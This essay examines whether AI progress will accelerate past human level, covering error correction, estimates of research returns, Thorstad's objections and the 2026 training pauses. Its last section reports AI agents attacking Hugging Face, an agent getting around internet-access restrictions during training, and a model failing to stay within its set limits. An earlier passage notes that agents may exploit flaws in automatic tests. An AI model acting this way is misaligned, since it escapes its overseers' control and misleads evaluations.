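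The more important objection is that errors can be corrected. People often make mistakes and still finish long projects, because they check their work. Suppose a checker catches 90% of the errors in the 100-step task, and the agent redoes those steps. Only about one step in 1,000 then has an undetected error, so the chance of completing the task correctly rises from 37% to about 90%.

This works well for software, where an agent can run tests and undo a change. It works less well when the agent has already sent an email to the wrong customer or cut a piece of material too short. The checker also has to notice errors that the agent missed, and another copy of the same model may overlook the same ones.

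Repeating a whole task helps less when a model tends to fail on the same tasks. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time. But if the model always succeeded on a third of tasks, always failed on another third, and succeeded half the time on the rest, roughly as GPT-5 did, three attempts would complete only about 63% of the tasks. No number of attempts could complete more than two-thirds. Someone would also have to recognise which attempt had worked.

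People can check an agent's work, but that takes time. Suppose an agent completes half of its four-hour tasks. If an employee checks each result in 30 minutes and redoes the failures, the average time per task falls from 4 hours to 2.5. If checking takes three hours, the average rises to 5 hours. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

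Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers in an internal survey would rather have the company's latest internal model than the help of a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. These researchers can choose which tasks to delegate and quickly judge the results. A customer who couldn't tell a good legal brief from a bad one would get less from an equally reliable agent.

### More code, fewer extra releases

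If people have to check and finish what AI produces, its output could grow much faster than the number of finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised software developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

At the top of that range, developers did 2.8 times as much coding but published 1.3 times as many releases, so each release involved more than twice as much coding as before. Some of the extra coding may have been small changes or corrections to AI's mistakes.

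Amdahl's law is another possible explanation. If writing code was 36% of the work behind a release, and only that part became 2.8 times as fast, the whole process would be about 1.3 times as fast (1/(0.64 + 0.36/2.8)). Even instant coding would make it only about 1.6 times as fast, because people would still have to decide what to build, review it and persuade colleagues to approve it. The researchers didn't measure the 36%, which was chosen to fit the result.

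Downloads did not rise to match the extra releases. The new software may have been less useful, or people may already have had most of the programs they wanted. In the second case, better programming alone would not bring in many more users.

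## What could speed up or stop progress beyond human level

Faster coding could matter more inside AI companies than elsewhere, because the software they write is the next generation of AI. So far, though, AI has improved mostly because people have kept spending more money on it and developing better chips and algorithms.

### What more effective compute buys

Genewein and colleagues use yearly growth factors of 1.5 for chips, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms. Multiplied together, these mean that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year, or a thousandfold in three years.

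If effective compute grows tenfold a year, AI capability could still grow at very different rates. Suppose each tenfold increase adds five points to a test score. If a model scores 50 this year, its successors would score 55 next year and 60 the year after, so exponential growth in compute would produce only steady gains. If capability instead grew in proportion to effective compute, it would also rise tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues think either is possible, as is anything in between.

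Multiplying the three factors also assumes that each would keep growing if the others stopped. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that pretraining algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest training runs, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some methods help mainly in large runs, so if spending stopped growing, algorithms might improve more slowly too.

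Even AI that had stopped getting smarter would become much cheaper if chips and algorithms kept improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given job would fall by a factor of at least four each year. At a factor of four, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

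AI could also speed up the research that produces better AI, a process called recursive improvement. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

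Cunningham and colleagues point out that the conclusion doesn't follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Suppose a machine takes a year to design a successor that works 10% faster. If the next improvement needs twice as much work, the successor will take almost 22 months to find it, so progress slows down even though the machines keep getting better.

AI can contribute to its successors by rewriting its own code or by producing data and tools that later models learn from, as AlphaZero did with its practice games. Genewein and colleagues add a third route, in which groups of agents specialise, save resources and use them to run more agents. They think weak forms of recursive improvement have already begun.

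### The returns to research

Recent models of recursive improvement depend heavily on *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort spent on it doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the effort makes the software four times as good. If *r* is 0.5, the effort must quadruple to make the software twice as good.

Suppose AI does all the research, and research speeds up in proportion to software quality. Each doubling of quality needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before, but research is twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

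| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | First five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 1.5 months | 17 months |
| 1.4 | 0.82 times | 2.7 months | 21 months |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 8 years | 15.5 years |

Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if *r* is below 1, but doesn't stop in either case. When *r* is 2, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into about 20 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, but such a model can still be useful for the years before it breaks down.

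The formula assumes that AI has taken over every part of the research and that *r* stays constant. It also assumes that hardware is fixed but sufficient for all the experiments, and that each improvement takes effect immediately.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They calculate that, without other bottlenecks, full automation could make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

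The estimates are very uncertain. Two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1, and one runs from 0.38 to 2.71. The data also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the progress that researchers attribute to better software may have depended on more hardware. In that case, the true *r* would be lower. The estimates also omit factors that could make it higher, such as improvements made after pretraining.

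The year-and-a-half figure also assumes that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, which is the average Chan and colleagues use. Ord explains that economists usually expect the speed of progress to less than double, because people duplicate one another's work. If doubling the researchers exactly doubled the speed of progress and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17.

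### Experiments and training time

An AI company that automated its research would have no shortage of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion word fragments a day, and that one researcher's daily work takes between 50,000 and 5 million. If expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's models, that output would be enough for 2 million to 200 million researchers.

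These researchers would still need computers for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Compute would be much less of an obstacle if small experiments reliably predict what will work at large scale, but nobody has enough data to settle this.

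Training a large model can also take three months or more. If every new model took that long, there could be at most four generations a year. Ord shows that growth can't reach infinity by a fixed date unless the time between generations shrinks towards zero. Developers can avoid some of the delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

Growth could still be extremely fast without reaching infinity. In one of Ord's equations, a quantity that starts at 10 reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10²⁰ after three, but it remains finite at all times.

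Ord also points out that many of these models describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because more efficient software only lets a company run more researchers of the same ability. Chan and colleagues note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of the company's AI research that Claude leads, with people providing only high-level supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so outsiders can't easily check the figure.

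Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. The two findings are compatible, because if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude would have to do half the work instantly to double the speed. It also helps people with the work they lead, so the true effect could be larger.

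Other evidence from inside the companies shows rapid change. By May 2026 AI was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's approved code, up from low single digits in January 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by coding models grew 100-fold in six months, though that share could still be small, since a rise from 0.01% to 1% is also a 100-fold increase.

AI's research decisions seem to be getting better too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview's choices beat those of human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models. A separate automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop, although workshops can have lower standards than main conferences.

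The results are worse when AI has to do open-ended research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 agents on unpublished research questions from papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they fit METR's finding that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgment.

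Naam analyzed OpenAI's real research tasks and found much slower improvement than METR's trend would predict, which is another reason for caution. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. AI has already taken over much of the routine work in AI research, but the evidence that it can direct the research is much weaker.

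### Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself

Chan and colleagues mainly ask what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more human researchers or compute. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms faster. The acceleration sustains itself if

*return to research × extra research effort from better AI × extra capability from better algorithms > 1*

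The three terms are elasticities, which measure how much a small proportional change in one quantity changes another. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at about 1 and the effect of better algorithms on capability at about 6.5. The remaining term must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining results from many benchmarks. On this scale, reaching the threshold requires each extra point to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by about 15%.

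Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual gain is 9% per point. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model available when the company launched its coding agent. A 9% gain per point, compounded over 16 points, is about fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. If the true gain was twofold, the gain per point was only about 4%. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain.

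This suggests the feedback loop was not strong enough to sustain itself over that period. But 9% is an average, and the gain from each point seems to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Outsiders might not notice when the loop crosses such a threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which improvements can start to amplify one another before overall progress visibly speeds up. Progress can also be rapid without this amplification, for example because companies are spending more. So the fast benchmark gains of 2026 are not by themselves evidence of an intelligence explosion.

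Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be limited to some abilities. AI could become much better at programming and mathematics, which help improve algorithms, while improving more slowly at work that is harder to check. Some improvements also run out quickly. If software already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, no amount of intelligence can make it more than twice as efficient.

Forecasts vary widely, and they are about different things. In a 2025 METR study, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029, while superforecasters gave 8%. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without people by the end of 2028. Such a system would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled its November update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion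 Will Happen in 2027 After All", according to the reference list of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

### Data, chips and money

Developers may run short of good text before the end of the decade. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress.

Models can generate more training text themselves, but training repeatedly on unfiltered output can make them worse. Models can do better by spending extra computing time improving their answers and then learning from the best ones. This works well when a computer can check the results, as in programming and mathematics. Testing a new treatment for a disease may require a slow and expensive experiment, so a shortage of data could hold back AI in medicine long after it stops mattering in software.

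Spending will probably become a limit too. If it grew 2.5 times a year, $100 billion would become almost $10 trillion in five years, about a third of the yearly output of the US economy. AI could help cover the cost by making companies richer, which would let them buy more chips and data. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that the economy may grow too slowly to keep up with the cost.

Companies also need places to put the chips, and local opposition ended at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Once installed, chips can sit idle much of the time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so buying twice as many doesn't always double the useful computation.

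### Limits of the current method

Today's training method may also be inadequate. Genewein and colleagues see broad agreement that simply training larger models on more text won't be enough for AGI. Developers have already added a great deal to that approach, and in some cases the later training stages now use more compute than pretraining.

Some faults may come from the training data. For example, web pages don't label each claim with how certain it is, which may be one reason models state false things confidently. Newer models do this less often, but nobody knows whether further additions to the current method will solve the problem or developers will need a different one.

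Developers also need a way to tell whether a new system is better. This becomes difficult when the system can do things no person can judge. Agents may exploit mistakes in an automatic test. Large scientific problems provide too little feedback, because a system may work for months before anyone knows whether it has succeeded. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI could help create new tests, though people would still need a reason to trust those tests.

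Lerchner's abstraction barrier would be a deeper limit. If models can't find new basic concepts by computation alone, they will have to discover them by interacting with the physical world. Genewein and colleagues think this could slow the growth of intelligence to the pace of experimental science. The barrier would matter most if further progress depended on new concepts about nature rather than better software.

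### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that recursive improvement will make AI's intelligence grow faster and faster until it exceeds ours by several orders of magnitude. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence.

Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth often levels off. In 1960 researchers fitted a curve to the growth of the world's population, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. When Thorstad wrote, forecasters expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The estimates of *r* provide some evidence that he didn't have in 2022, but their intervals are too wide to meet his standard.

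Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Computer chips kept improving from 1971 to 2014, but research productivity in the industry fell by a factor of 18. He thinks AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the difficulty comes from the subject, not the researcher.

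Models of recursive improvement already account for the increasing difficulty of research. An *r* above 1 means that the research workforce grows fast enough to make up for it. An 18-fold increase over 43 years is only about 7% a year. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months. This is a good reply for the part of research that consists of thinking, but the extra researchers would not automatically have 18 times as many chips for experiments.

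Thorstad's next objection is a version of Amdahl's law. If the steps that take up nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time become instant, the whole algorithm runs only ten times as fast. This is a strong argument against unlimited acceleration, but a tenfold speedup in AI research would already match the acceleration that Chan and colleagues consider radical.

Chan and colleagues accept that limited resources and the laws of physics must also stop the growth eventually, but they don't know how much progress is possible before then.

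His last general objection is that exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady gains in performance. He cites evidence from chess, Go, protein structure, weather forecasting and oil reserve modelling. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but it would be strange to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

However, whether a gain looks steady or exponential depends partly on the scale. In chess, every 400 Elo points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Neither scale directly measures intelligence. This dependence on scale weakens Thorstad's objection, but it is also a problem for predictions that AI will become "a thousand times more intelligent".

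Thorstad is more persuasive when he criticises earlier arguments for an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a more intelligent system would be at least proportionately better at designing AI. His evidence was that Alan Turing could design a computer and an average person could not. As Thorstad says, one example from the beginning of a field is weak evidence that returns will stay high once researchers have found the easy improvements.

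In a model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity after 18. The model assumes that improvements become easier as the AI gets smarter. Bostrom based this assumption partly on the past growth of computing power. He treated the effort behind that growth as constant, but chip companies had greatly increased their research spending. The newer models avoid this mistake by estimating how much progress each increase in effort has produced.

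Thorstad's objections make a sudden jump to vastly superhuman AI less likely, but they don't show that AI will stop at human level. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge.

### Deliberate slowing and the 2026 pauses

Governments and companies could also choose to slow AI development. Several pauses in 2026 showed that leading companies will do this after a serious incident, at least for a few weeks.

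After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic (2026) said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

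In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The company said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it.

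These pauses probably had little effect on the long-term trend. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, two weeks of growth adds only about 9%. Pausing one company's training also doesn't stop others from making chips or improving algorithms. OpenAI published its 722 mathematical manuscripts less than two weeks after news of the September pause, although its model may have produced them earlier.

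A longer slowdown would be harder to maintain because a company or country that stopped alone could fall behind its rivals. Genewein and colleagues think effective global coordination may be unrealistic, but say a large accident could change what voters and governments will accept. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how much AI capabilities can increase in a given period. Such a limit would need an agreed measure of capability and a way for countries to check their rivals' compliance.
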